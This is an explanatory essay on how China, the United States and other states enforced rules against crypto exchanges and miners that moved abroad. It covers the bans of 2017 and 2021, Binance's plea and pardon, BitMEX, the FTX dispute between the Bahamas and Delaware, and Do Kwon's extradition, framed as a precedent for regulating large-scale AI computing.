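China banned the sale of new digital tokens in September 2017, and exchanges there suspended trading or moved abroad. In 2021 it banned bitcoin mining, and many miners took their machines to other countries. Exchanges could leave quickly because they consisted mainly of software, accounts and staff, whereas miners had to ship hardware and find buildings and power supplies abroad. Mining is therefore the closest precedent for an order against large-scale computing, although AI hardware differs from mining machines in important ways.

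### The ban of September 2017

In an initial coin offering, a business raises money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public, and buyers can then trade them on an exchange. On 4 September 2017 the People's Bank of China and six other agencies ordered all such offerings to stop immediately. The agencies considered the offerings illegal and disruptive to economic and financial stability, according to a translation published by CoinDesk (2017). They also barred token trading platforms from exchanging tokens for legal tender, as China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2017) records.

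In the following days, press reports described a plan to shut every bitcoin exchange in the country. A legal briefing on JD Supra predicted that this would severely limit the ability of people in China to buy or sell bitcoin for yuan. Platforms based in China were already suspending trading when a formal government order against them was still only speculation, according to *China Halts ICOs and Token Sales and China-Based Trading Platforms Suspend Trading* (House, Vance and Shao, 2017).

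### Binance's moves to Japan, Malta and no headquarters

Changpeng Zhao founded the exchange Binance in June 2017, after working as chief technology officer of OKCoin, an older exchange. Within 45 days Binance had more than 120,000 users, almost a quarter of them in the United States. When the Chinese crackdown began that September, Binance moved to Japan. Leaving China evidently did not hold it back. By March 2018 it had the largest trading volume of any crypto exchange, according to White (2024), in *The charges against Binance*.

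Binance then moved twice more, according to White, a critic of the crypto industry. In 2018 Japanese regulators warned Binance about operating without a licence, and it left for Malta, which had a reputation for welcoming crypto businesses. In 2020 Malta announced that Binance had no licence there either, and from then on the company claimed to have no headquarters. Zhao settled in the United Arab Emirates, and from 2021 most of the senior managers worked there or elsewhere in Asia. Binance also tried not to appear Chinese. Yi He, its co-founder, kept a low profile partly because she feared that people who heard her speak Mandarin would think Binance was a Chinese exchange.

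Japan and Malta could object to what Binance did on their territory, but the company could move again and keep its customers in other countries. Giving up a headquarters removed one basis for jurisdiction over Binance, but countries where its managers or customers lived could still claim jurisdiction on that ground. The United States relied on Binance's American customers when it brought the charges to which the company pleaded guilty in November 2023.

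### China's power over staff who stayed

An exchange that left China could still serve Chinese residents over the internet, and it might still employ people in the country. For example, if an exchange registered in Malta has twenty engineers in Shanghai and Chinese police arrest them, it may lose its software team.

In 2021 the Chinese authorities issued a notice that became their main policy document on virtual currency trading. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), the restriction on offshore companies before 2026 covered their employees and affiliates in China. It thus applied to people the state could compel, wherever the company was registered.

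On 6 February 2026 eight Chinese authorities replaced the 2021 notice with a broader one, which bars foreign companies and individuals from providing virtual currency services in any form to clients in China without authorisation. Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation, stablecoins and other virtual currency* finds that the new notice otherwise prohibits much the same activities as the old one. According to Zhou's *China clarifies oversight of virtual currency activities* (2026), the government also placed Chinese companies' overseas crypto business under strict oversight, so these companies could no longer assume that business abroad was outside the rules.

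Han Kun compares the change to American laws that cover conduct abroad if it has effects in the United States, and advises foreign firms to watch how China enforces the change. In Goldsmith's terms, the putative scope of Chinese law now covers an exchange with no staff or assets in the country, but the enforceable scope has grown much less. The authorities issued this wider ban more than eight years after Binance left, which suggests they still saw foreign services to Chinese clients as a problem.

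### What miners had to move

Bitcoin miners run machines that rapidly guess answers to a numerical puzzle. The first miner to find a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses per second. Miners measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

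The bitcoin network pays whichever miner solves each puzzle first, in any country, so a miner that leaves China does not need Chinese customers. China therefore cannot control it by cutting off its customers, as a state can with a bookmaker or a broker. But mining depends on machines that use a great deal of electricity, so the state that hosts them has considerable power over the miner, while the home state has very little once the machines are gone.

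Chinese miners were used to moving. In 2020 Sichuan's share of the country's bitcoin mining rose from 14.9 per cent at the start of the rainy season to 61.1 per cent at its peak, because miners brought their machines there for cheap hydropower. Over the same period, the share in Xinjiang, where miners used mainly coal power, fell from 55.1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. These figures come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance and appear in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

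China's share of world mining had also been falling well before the ban. In the Cambridge data, it fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, while the American share grew from 4.1 to 16.8 per cent. Chinese miners may not have been leaving during this period, because a country's share also falls when mining grows faster elsewhere.

### Six months to recover

The Chinese government ordered miners to stop in mid-2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation. The network's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, close to China's share just before the crackdown. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, inferred from this that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. China's reported share was zero in July and August.

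After China, then the world's largest bitcoin mining country, banned mining, the network's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. It recovered almost to its level before the ban in about six months, reaching 193.64 EH/s by 21 December, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

Whether the ban worked depends on what China wanted from it. It sharply cut mining in China, at least for a time, which helped if the aim was to save Chinese electricity. But it did not lastingly reduce mining worldwide, and research cited by Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that it increased bitcoin's environmental footprint. Kerr's point about how much compliance a law needs applies here, because a government can accept an activity's growth abroad if it only wants the activity off its own territory, but not if it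 wants the activity to end everywhere.

### Where the machines went

The United States became the largest mining country, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. Their shares are a poor measure of how many machines they received, because every other country's share would have risen as the total shrank, even if Chinese miners had switched off all their machines and moved none abroad. The table compares shares in April and August 2021, and its middle column shows the share each country would have had if China's 46 per cent had vanished and nothing else had changed.

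| Country | Share in April 2021 | Share if only China had stopped | Reported share in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 8.5% | 3.1% |

The arithmetic alone would have produced about three-quarters of the American gain in share, so absolute figures are more informative. Mining in the United States grew from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 42.74 EH/s in August and 70.97 EH/s in January 2022, so a large amount of equipment started up there. At the end of 2021, Georgia had 31 per cent of American mining, and Texas and Kentucky about 11 per cent each. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that cheap electricity, space in existing facilities and favourable state laws attracted the miners.

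Some of this equipment came from China, but the data do not show who owned a machine or where it came from. American mining had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and miners there would probably have bought new machines even without the ban.

Kazakhstan was a less reliable host. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators. By mid-2026, after years of electricity rationing and further enforcement, the country's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s and it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

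Russia had abundant energy and a border with China, but its hashrate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.74 EH/s in January 2022. Its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining at the time, which may have deterred investors. Russian mining later recovered strongly, and Philpot ranks the country second in the world in 2026.

### Mining that never left

In September 2021, after two months at zero, China reappeared in the Cambridge data with 30.47 EH/s of computing power, or 22.29 per cent of the world total. Miners could hardly have built or found that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge Judge Business School thought it more likely that many had kept working, or soon resumed, while disguising their locations.

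Cambridge based its map on data from mining pools. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. A pool's operator can see the internet address from which each miner's machines connect. Several pools used these addresses to total their miners' computing power by country, and sent Cambridge only the totals. Cambridge combined them and assumed that the rest of the network was spread across countries in the same way.

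A miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy, a computer that passes on traffic for others, appears to be wherever the proxy is. The researchers knew of no large mining operations in Germany or Ireland, yet in the data the two countries together had about 9 per cent of world mining in August 2021 and about 5 per cent in January 2022. The drop is consistent with Chinese miners switching from foreign proxies to Chinese ones once they felt safer. They had a financial reason to switch, because a distant proxy slows the connection and a miner whose answer arrives late can lose the reward.

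Proxies in those two countries cannot explain all of China's return, because the two together had about 11 EH/s in August, roughly a third of China's reported total for September. Other miners may have hidden behind proxies elsewhere or switched their machines back on in September.

The world hashrate fell 38 per cent in June, which shows that a great many machines stopped in the original shutdown. Miners who kept running behind proxies would not have lowered the hashrate, which does not depend on internet addresses. The location data are misleading mainly about July and August, when the map showed no mining in China but some had probably resumed. Underground miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over small sites to avoid detection.

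According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the pools that supplied data covered only 32 to 38 per cent of the network, and most had once had their headquarters in China. This sample could have exaggerated China's share before the ban, although Chinese pools also had many foreign members.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's mining map ends in January 2022, when it put China's share of the world's hashrate at 21.11 per cent. The centre later surveyed mining companies directly, and 49 firms with a combined 48 per cent of the world's hashrate replied. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) put 75.4 per cent of these firms' mining in the United States. The centre warned that American firms had been much more willing to take part, and mentioned another estimate that put the American share at 36 per cent.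 The survey collected no hashrate data from China, so it does not show how much mining survived there.

More recent figures come from the industry. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the last quarter of 2025, with 14.1 per cent of the world's hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. The data company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 per cent around the same time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). The report attributed the revival of mining to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces.

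Philpot estimates China's share of the world's hashrate at 12.2 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s, which still puts it in third place. He attributes the decline over the previous year to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business everywhere, and American mining fell by 8 per cent in one quarter, partly because operators converted sites to AI computing. But China's hashrate fell by about a fifth between the two Hashrate Index estimates, while the world's fell by about 9 per cent, so prices alone probably do not explain the Chinese decline.

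Nobody outside the industry can easily check these numbers. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which runs mining pools and trades mining machines. Luxor therefore knows some of the market directly, but it also has a commercial interest in the whole market. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported suppliers' claims that brokers were sending large batches of machines to Xinjiang, but could not verify them in a region of more than 1.6 million square kilometres where miners work in secret.

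If the estimates are roughly right, China has more mining capacity today than before the ban. Its share of the network in April 2021 was 46 per cent, which would have been about 89 EH/s even if the network had been as large as it was that December. In 2026 its capacity is an estimated 115 EH/s. China does not necessarily have more machines or use more electricity for mining, because newer machines make more guesses for the same power.

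## How the United States prosecuted offshore crypto exchanges

In November 2023 Binance, which had left China six years earlier, pleaded guilty to US federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, flew to Seattle from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to plead guilty as well, and later spent four months in prison. The United States acted as a market state, since it was neither the country Binance had left nor the one where Zhao lived.

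### How American law applied to an offshore exchange

Prosecutors and regulators used three sets of rules. One was the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires businesses that transmit money for American customers to register with the Treasury, identify those customers and report suspicious transactions. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, Garland explained that serving American customers made Binance a US financial institution.

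US sanctions law forbids Americans to trade with people in certain countries, such as Iran. Binance, a foreign company, used software that automatically matched buyers with sellers. If a customer in Ohio offered to buy one bitcoin and a customer in Tehran offered to sell one at the same price, the software could pair their orders, and the American would trade with an Iranian without knowing it. Binance knew that it had many customers in both countries and did nothing to prevent them from trading with each other. Between January 2018 and May 2022, it caused more than $898 million of such trades, according to the Justice Department announcement *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), which the IRS republished.

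The third set of rules covers derivatives. The CFTC, the US swaps regulator, accused Binance of illegally running a derivatives exchange for Americans.

All three applied because Binance had American customers. Foreign investors had escaped Sweden's share tax by changing brokers, but Binance could not escape these duties to the United States by moving its staff and servers. It could do so only by turning Americans away, and in June 2019 it announced that it would.

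### How Binance kept its American customers

Binance said in that announcement that it would block Americans from its main site, Binance.com, and open a separate, registered exchange for them called Binance.US. It moved some customers to the new exchange but tried to keep the most valuable part of the American market on Binance.com. Earlier that year, Zhao had told senior managers that this market represented 20 to 30 per cent of the company's potential revenue.

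These were the "VIP" customers, who traded in large volumes. Their trading also benefited other customers, because an exchange with many active traders can fill orders quickly. Zhao and other executives planned to contact American VIPs and help them open new accounts in the name of an offshore company. Employees also called VIPs and encouraged them to give information suggesting they were outside the United States.

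More than a year after the announcement, an internal Binance monthly report still put 16 per cent of registered users in the United States, more than in any other country. The next report dropped the American category and classed those users as "UNKWN", for unknown. In October 2020 this group made up about 17 per cent of the total.

Zhao wrote in a September 2019 chat message that Binance would not have grown so large if it had blocked Americans from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". For years customers could trade after giving only an email address. Binance began to require proof of identity in August 2021, but let existing customers trade without it until May 2022.

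Most of this evidence comes from prosecutors, who had an interest in making the company look bad. But Binance admitted the central facts in its plea, and Zhao admitted he had known about the American customers and the duties that came with serving them.

### The penalty and the monitors

Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, failing to register as a money transmitter and violating sanctions. It agreed to forfeit about $2.5 billion and pay a fine of about $1.8 billion. The Justice Department counted roughly $1.8 billion of this total towards the company's settlements with the CFTC and the Treasury, so the penalties that the agencies announced separately overlap. The department reduced the penalty by 20 per cent for cooperation, but it did not give full credit because Binance had been slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings at which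 executives discussed American law.

According to the Justice Department, Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. The penalty was about 2.7 times that amount. But Binance also kept the worldwide growth that American trading had helped it achieve, which this comparison leaves out.

The settlement also changed how Binance had to operate. The Justice Department required an independent monitor for three years. The Record's *Binance agrees to pay $4.3 billion for money laundering violations* reports that the Treasury imposed its own monitor for five years, with access to Binance's books, records and systems. It also reports that the Treasury required the company to leave the United States completely. If Binance broke these terms, the Treasury could collect a further $150 million that it had suspended. Binance also had to review its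 past transactions and report the suspicious ones, and Zhao had to resign as chief executive.

Binance left China in September 2017, so the enforcement lag was about six years and two months. The lag was arguably shorter, because Binance began checking its customers' identities in 2021, perhaps in response to regulators' attention. The earlier action by Japan and Malta does not count as the end of the lag, because it mainly changed where Binance claimed to be based.

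### Why Zhao came to Seattle

The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE, where Zhao lived with his partner and three young children. He had accepted an offer of Emirati citizenship. Prosecutors admitted that they could not secure his return if he went home and decided to stay, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Founder Seeks to Prove He's Not a Flight Risk*.

Zhao surrendered as part of a negotiated deal. Fortune (2024) reported that he decided to come to the United States only after many months of talks between the Justice Department and Binance's lawyers, and that the option of staying in Dubai gave him leverage. His lawyers made a similar point in *Defendant's Opposition to Government's Motion for Review of Magistrate Judge's Ruling* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), writing that without his decision to travel and plead guilty, the government would have had no criminal or civil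 settlement.

Zhao also had reason to expect a light sentence. Under the plea agreement, the sentencing guidelines recommended 10 to 18 months, half of which he might have been able to serve outside prison, and his lawyers planned to ask for less. According to FinanceFeeds' *CZ Breaks Silence on Prison Experience and Trump Pardon at Davos*, he later said he had not expected to go to prison because earlier cases of this kind had usually ended in home confinement or a deferred prosecution.

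In court, Zhao said he wanted to take responsibility and "close this chapter in my life". In an interview published in April 2026, he said he could have stayed safely in the UAE but came to protect the exchange and the wider industry, according to Crypto Craft's *Binance founder CZ says he was safe abroad*. Both statements served his interests, the first because he was asking the judge to let him go home. In *Did Binance ex-chief CZ really come to the US voluntarily?*, Protos doubts that he acted freely, noting that for years he had declined invitations to events in the United States and Canada.

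Zhao may have cared as much about his company's position as his own. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, warned that any institution that wanted the benefits of the American financial system had to follow its rules, wherever it was located. If Zhao had stayed in Dubai, his company would have faced the charges without a settlement. He owned the business, so avoiding that outcome is a plausible motive for leaving.

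Once Zhao had arrived, the United States had power over him that it had lacked before, as Turkey did over Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus* once he came ashore. A magistrate judge agreed to let Zhao wait for his sentence in the UAE on a $175 million bond, and observed that he had had "no obligation to come". Prosecutors appealed, and on 7 December 2023 a district judge ruled that he had to stay in the continental United States, because most of his wealth was abroad and he might be willing to lose the bond (Roberts, 2023, *Binance founder Changpeng Zhao must stay in the U.S. for sentencing*).

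### His sentence and pardon

Prosecutors asked for Zhao to serve three years in prison, twice the top of the guideline range, while the defence asked for probation, according to the Bangkok Post (2024). On 30 April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months and fined him $50 million.

President Donald Trump pardoned Binance founder Changpeng Zhao on 21 October 2025, more than a year after Zhao had served his sentence. According to The Record's *Trump pardons former Binance CEO after guilty plea*, the White House press secretary criticised the three-year term that prosecutors had sought and declared the previous administration's "war on crypto" over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao, high-profile cryptocurrency figure* (2025) reported that Zhao had deep ties to World Liberty Financial, a crypto venture of Trump and his sons. Semafor's *Trump pardons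 billionaire Binance founder* (2025) reported that the pardon followed extensive lobbying by Zhao and Binance, and that Binance had boosted the Trump family's crypto interests by billions of dollars.

Trump's pardon of Zhao did not cover Binance. The warrant (Trump, 2025) names only Zhao and his criminal case, and Binance had pleaded guilty in a separate case. In April 2026, the Treasury wrote to Binance asking for records and interviews with employees about possible sanctions violations, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

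That autumn the head of the Justice Department's criminal division said officials were reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 agreement. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had just asked a court to order the forfeiture of $61 million that they traced to Iranian black-market oil sales. They said the money had passed through Binance, but they had not accused the exchange or its employees of wrongdoing. If the company broke the agreement, it could face the old charges again and billions of dollars in new fines, as The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* explains.

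### The earlier case against BitMEX

The United States had already used the Bank Secrecy Act against BitMEX, an exchange for crypto derivatives. *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says* (Srivastava, M J and Babu, 2025) reports that prosecutors accused the company and its founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, of operating between 2015 and 2020 without properly checking customers or guarding against money laundering. BitMEX was an easier target than Binance because it had offices as well as customers in the United States, as ForkLog reports. Even so, prosecutors did not bring charges until 2020.

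BitMEX's three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to forfeit $10 million each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025). None of them went to prison. Hayes received two years' probation, including six months of home confinement. Delo received 30 months of supervision and the third founder received less than two years, both without home confinement. The company paid $100 million in 2021 to settle with the CFTC and the Treasury, according to Coin360, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025.

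Ten weeks after that fine, Trump pardoned the founders, a senior employee named Gregory Dwyer, and HDR Global Trading, the company that operated BitMEX. The Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025) lists all five pardons with the original sentences.

| | Binance | BitMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the United States | American customers | American customers and offices |
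| Main offences | Weak money-laundering controls, failure to register, sanctions violations | Weak money-laundering controls |
| Company's penalty | $4.3 billion | $100 million (2021) and $100 million (2025) |
| Founders' penalty | Four months in prison and a $50 million fine | Probation and $10 million each |
| Time before the US acted | About six years from leaving China to the plea | About five years from the first offences to the charges |
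| Pardon | Zhao, October 2025 | Founders, Dwyer and the company, March 2025 |

The pardons removed little punishment. Zhao had left prison long before his, and the probation terms of Hayes, Delo, Reed and Dwyer had all been due to end by December 2024, so among the BitMEX defendants only the company was still serving a sentence. The larger effect is probably to weaken deterrence, since the founder of another exchange may now hope for a pardon too. Kerr's observation that online enforcement depends on political support applies here, because the United States had found a way to reach these people and then a new government decided that it should not have prosecuted them.

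### Binance's licence in Abu Dhabi

In December 2025 Binance obtained a licence from the regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone in the UAE with its own courts and English-based common law. The zone said in a statement carried by Zawya that it had given no other crypto exchange a global licence. The approval covers an exchange, a clearing house and a broker-dealer, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had put $2 billion into Binance in March 2025. Binance had still not chosen a global headquarters, but it now had a regulator for its worldwide platform.

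Binance soon needed help from the zone's courts. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange, which analysts called the largest crypto theft on record. The US Justice Department blamed North Korean military hackers. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi judge granted Binance a worldwide freezing order in November. The order covers about 26,000 digital wallets thought to hold the stolen assets. The $6.5 billion is the limit of the order, not an amount Binance has recovered.

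The court has no direct power over hackers in North Korea, so its order depends on intermediaries. Binance said that some exchanges and token issuers would release frozen funds only with a formal court order. The issuer of a dollar-linked token can block it, but no company can freeze the cryptocurrency ether, as The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) points out. The FBI separately seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Binance had spent years avoiding a legal home, but after the theft it relied on a court in its host state and on police from the United States, which had prosecuted it.

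### How far American power reached

Officials presented the Binance case as proof that a crypto company could not escape American law by operating from abroad. The facts support this for companies that want American customers. The United States obtained a very large penalty, removed the founder from his post and ordered the exchange out of the American market.

Its influence also extended beyond American customers, because the monitors could examine the whole company. Binance said in February 2026 that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its staff, worked on compliance. The figure is Binance's own, and Bloomberg reported that senior compliance staff had since left, but it is a large change for a business that once asked customers only for an email address.

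Binance kept operating after the settlement and was still the largest exchange in December 2025, with about 35 per cent of the world market. The case also did not help China, the home state, enforce its own ban. American prosecutors punished Binance for serving Americans without proper controls, and had no reason to punish it for offering a service that China had prohibited.

The United States also needed Zhao's consent to imprison him. He had an American case to settle because his company had earned well over a billion dollars from American customers. A founder in Dubai who had never served Americans would have had much less reason to fly to the United States.

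## When several states claim the same firm, as with FTX and Terraform

When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, courts in the Bahamas and Delaware each took control of part of it, and the dispute over its assets ended in a settlement. Terraform, a crypto company registered in Singapore, had collapsed six months earlier, and South Korea and the United States both asked Montenegro to hand over Terraform's founder, Do Kwon. Montenegro had to choose between the two requests because only one country at a time can imprison a person, whereas courts can divide a failed company's money between creditors in several countries.

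### How two courts came to control FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded FTX in 2019 and moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. Its Bahamian subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, registered under a 2020 law written for digital-asset businesses. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, FTX could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned.

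On 10 November the Securities Commission of The Bahamas suspended FTX Digital's licence and asked the Bahamian Supreme Court to put the company into provisional liquidation, and the court appointed a liquidator the same day. On 11 November the parent company, FTX Trading, and about 100 affiliates filed in Delaware for chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep its property while a court supervises the payment of its debts. FTX Digital stayed out of the American case because the Bahamian one had begun a day earlier, as the restructuring lawyers Koenig and Abbe explain in *"Hashing" It Out* (2025).

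A chapter 11 filing automatically forbids others to take the company's property. Under American law, this ban applies worldwide, but a US court can enforce it only against people who have something to lose in the United States. On 12 November the Bahamian commission obtained a court order to move FTX's digital assets into wallets the commission controlled. FTX's new American managers objected in FTX's *Emergency Motion Pursuant to Fed R. Bankr. P. 1014(b)* (2022), saying they had credible evidence that the Bahamian government had directed unauthorised access to FTX's systems. They cited messages in which Bankman-Fried and Wang said that Bahamian regulators had told them to make transfers.

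The Securities Commission of The Bahamas replied in its *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) that it had acted to protect customers from hackers, and that the thefts FTX itself reported proved this was necessary. It also did not believe FTX Digital was a party to the American case. Each side could cite its own country's law, but neither had yet established which company owned the assets.

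The Bahamian commission and FTX's American managers also disagreed about what the assets were worth. The commission valued them at $3.5 billion and FTX at $296 million (Knauth, 2023, *FTX says Bahamas regulators hold $296 million, not $3.5 billion*). The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2023) said that FTX's figure relied on incomplete information, and complained that the American managers were keeping the liquidators out of FTX's records, which were stored on Amazon's cloud servers. The Bahamas thus held the wallets without the data needed to work out whose money was in them, which the American side had.

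The liquidators also needed help from an American court. Chapter 15 of the US bankruptcy code lets a court recognise a foreign insolvency case and assist the people running it. The liquidators applied in New York instead of Delaware, partly because FTX Digital had a $15,000 retainer there. FTX called this a blatant attempt to avoid the Delaware court, and within a week the liquidators agreed to move the application. They had argued that some of FTX's cryptocurrency was in New York, but no court had to decide where a cryptocurrency is located.

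Bankman-Fried wanted the Bahamas to prevail. He wrote to a journalist at Vox that he regretted the American filings and hoped to "win a jurisdictional battle vs. Delaware". FTX's managers cited these messages as a sign that he was supporting the liquidators' efforts, but the messages do not show that the liquidators were acting for him. The Bahamian court had removed him from control of FTX Digital before the American case began.

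### How the two sides divided FTX's assets

The most money depended on which company FTX's international customers had dealt with. If it was FTX Digital, the liquidators in Nassau had a strong claim to the assets behind those customers' accounts, while if it was FTX Trading, the assets belonged in the Delaware case.

In January 2023 the two sides put this question off and agreed to work in parallel. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Cooperation Agreement* (2023) sets out the terms. The courts would recognise each other's cases, but neither recognition would take effect without the other. The liquidators would lead the sale of FTX's property in the Bahamas, subject to the American side's approval, and recover $45 million of a dollar-linked token frozen there. The American side would recover everything not assigned to the liquidators.

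The truce ended in March, when the American side asked the Delaware court to declare that FTX Digital had no ownership interest in the other companies' cryptocurrency, cash, intellectual property or customer information. The liquidators wanted the Bahamian court to decide what FTX Digital owned, and asked the Delaware judge to rule that the American freeze did not prevent this. In July he refused and sent both sides to mediation. The liquidators could have gone to the Bahamian court anyway, but would have risked losing American cooperation and access to most of FTX's assets.

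In December 2023 the two sides agreed to pool their assets. Most international customers could choose either the Bahamian or the American process and receive about the same share at about the same time. The liquidators explained in a guide for customers that the companies' affairs were "so hopelessly commingled" that nobody could tell which company a customer had dealt with. The Bahamian court approved the settlement on 22 January 2024, and the Delaware court approved it two days later.

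Delaware had the stronger position throughout. Most of the companies were in the Delaware case, the judge there had blocked the Bahamian liquidators' attempt to settle ownership in Nassau, and the American side lent the liquidators money to run their own proceeding. But the Bahamas kept its liquidation and its lead role over local property, because an American sale of land in Nassau would have needed Bahamian cooperation. Both sides also had reason to fear the legal costs of continuing to fight. Koenig and Abbe cite estimates of about $1.9 billion for Nortel, a telecommunications company whose creditors fought over its assets in two countries.

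Customers could expect to recover the full cash value that their claims had on the date of the bankruptcy. Crypto prices then rose sharply, but someone who had kept one bitcoin at FTX received roughly its November 2022 price of $17,000, with interest, instead of a bitcoin.

### Bankman-Fried's extradition and the charges it ruled out

The Bahamas competed for FTX's assets but did not try to keep its founder. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022 at the request of the United States. He first resisted extradition, then consented and flew to New York on 21 December. Unlike the UAE, the Bahamas had an extradition treaty with the United States, and fraud was a crime in both countries.

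The extradition limited the charges prosecutors could bring. Under the rule of specialty, a state may try an extradited person only for the offences for which he was surrendered, unless the surrendering state agrees to more. Otherwise a government could request someone's extradition for fraud and then try him for an offence that the surrendering state would never have accepted.

Bankman-Fried faced eight charges when he left the Bahamas. The Bahamian government later said it had not intended to surrender him on one of them, conspiracy to break campaign finance law, and American prosecutors dropped that charge in July 2023. They had also added five charges after his arrival, including bribery of Chinese officials. These needed Bahamian consent, and a court in Nassau barred the government from consenting until his lawyers could argue against it. The American judge moved the five charges to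 a second trial, which prosecutors abandoned in December 2023.

By then a jury had convicted him on the remaining seven counts. In March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Because of specialty, prosecutors lost almost half of the 13 charges they had brought, but he still received a long sentence. The rule would matter more to someone whose main offence was legal in the host state.

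Bankman-Fried has so far failed to overturn his conviction. The trial judge denied him a new trial in April 2026, and a federal appeals court unanimously rejected his appeal on 12 June. He had applied for a presidential pardon a few days earlier. In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He argues that the trial judge let prosecutors suggest that customers had lost heavily but did not let him show that FTX had enough assets to repay them. The appeals court had rejected his argument that there was no loss, because fraud does not require an intention to leave the victim worse off overall. He also claims that the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The Supreme Court was due to decide later in 2026 whether to take the case.

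### Two requests for Do Kwon

Terraform issued TerraUSD, a token that was supposed to stay at one dollar because its holders could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of another Terraform token, Luna. Both tokens crashed in May 2022, and investors lost more than $40 billion. Kwon, a South Korean citizen, had gone to Singapore shortly before the crash. In September a South Korean court issued a warrant for his arrest, and Singapore's police said he was no longer there.

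In a conversation recorded around August 2022, Kwon said he had been seeking "political protection" from several countries and was "pretty comfortable" that none would extradite him, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Police in Montenegro arrested him on 23 March 2023 for trying to use a fraudulent passport. South Korea then requested his extradition as his home country, and the United States did so because Terraform had taken money from investors there.

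Montenegro's courts repeatedly changed their decision on which country's extradition request to grant. In February 2024 the High Court in Podgorica chose the United States. An appeals court overturned this, and in March the High Court chose South Korea, whose request the judges considered earlier. The Supreme Court annulled that decision in April. Lower courts again favoured South Korea that summer, but in September the Supreme Court held that both requests met the legal conditions and that the justice minister, not the courts, had to choose.

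In December the minister chose the United States. He said most of the legal criteria, including the seriousness and location of the offences, favoured the American request. Diplomatic considerations may have influenced him too, but the official reasons do not show it. Montenegro handed Kwon over on 31 December 2024, more than 21 months after his arrest, whereas Bankman-Fried had reached New York within ten days of being arrested.

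Kwon pleaded guilty in August 2025 to one count of conspiracy and one of wire fraud. On 11 December a judge sentenced him to 15 years, although prosecutors had agreed to seek no more than 12 and Kwon had suggested five. He also had to forfeit over $19 million, a tiny fraction of what investors had lost. According to ForkLog, the judge gave him credit for 17 months and 8 days of custody before his extradition. The other four months of his detention match the sentence Montenegro gave him for the passport offence.

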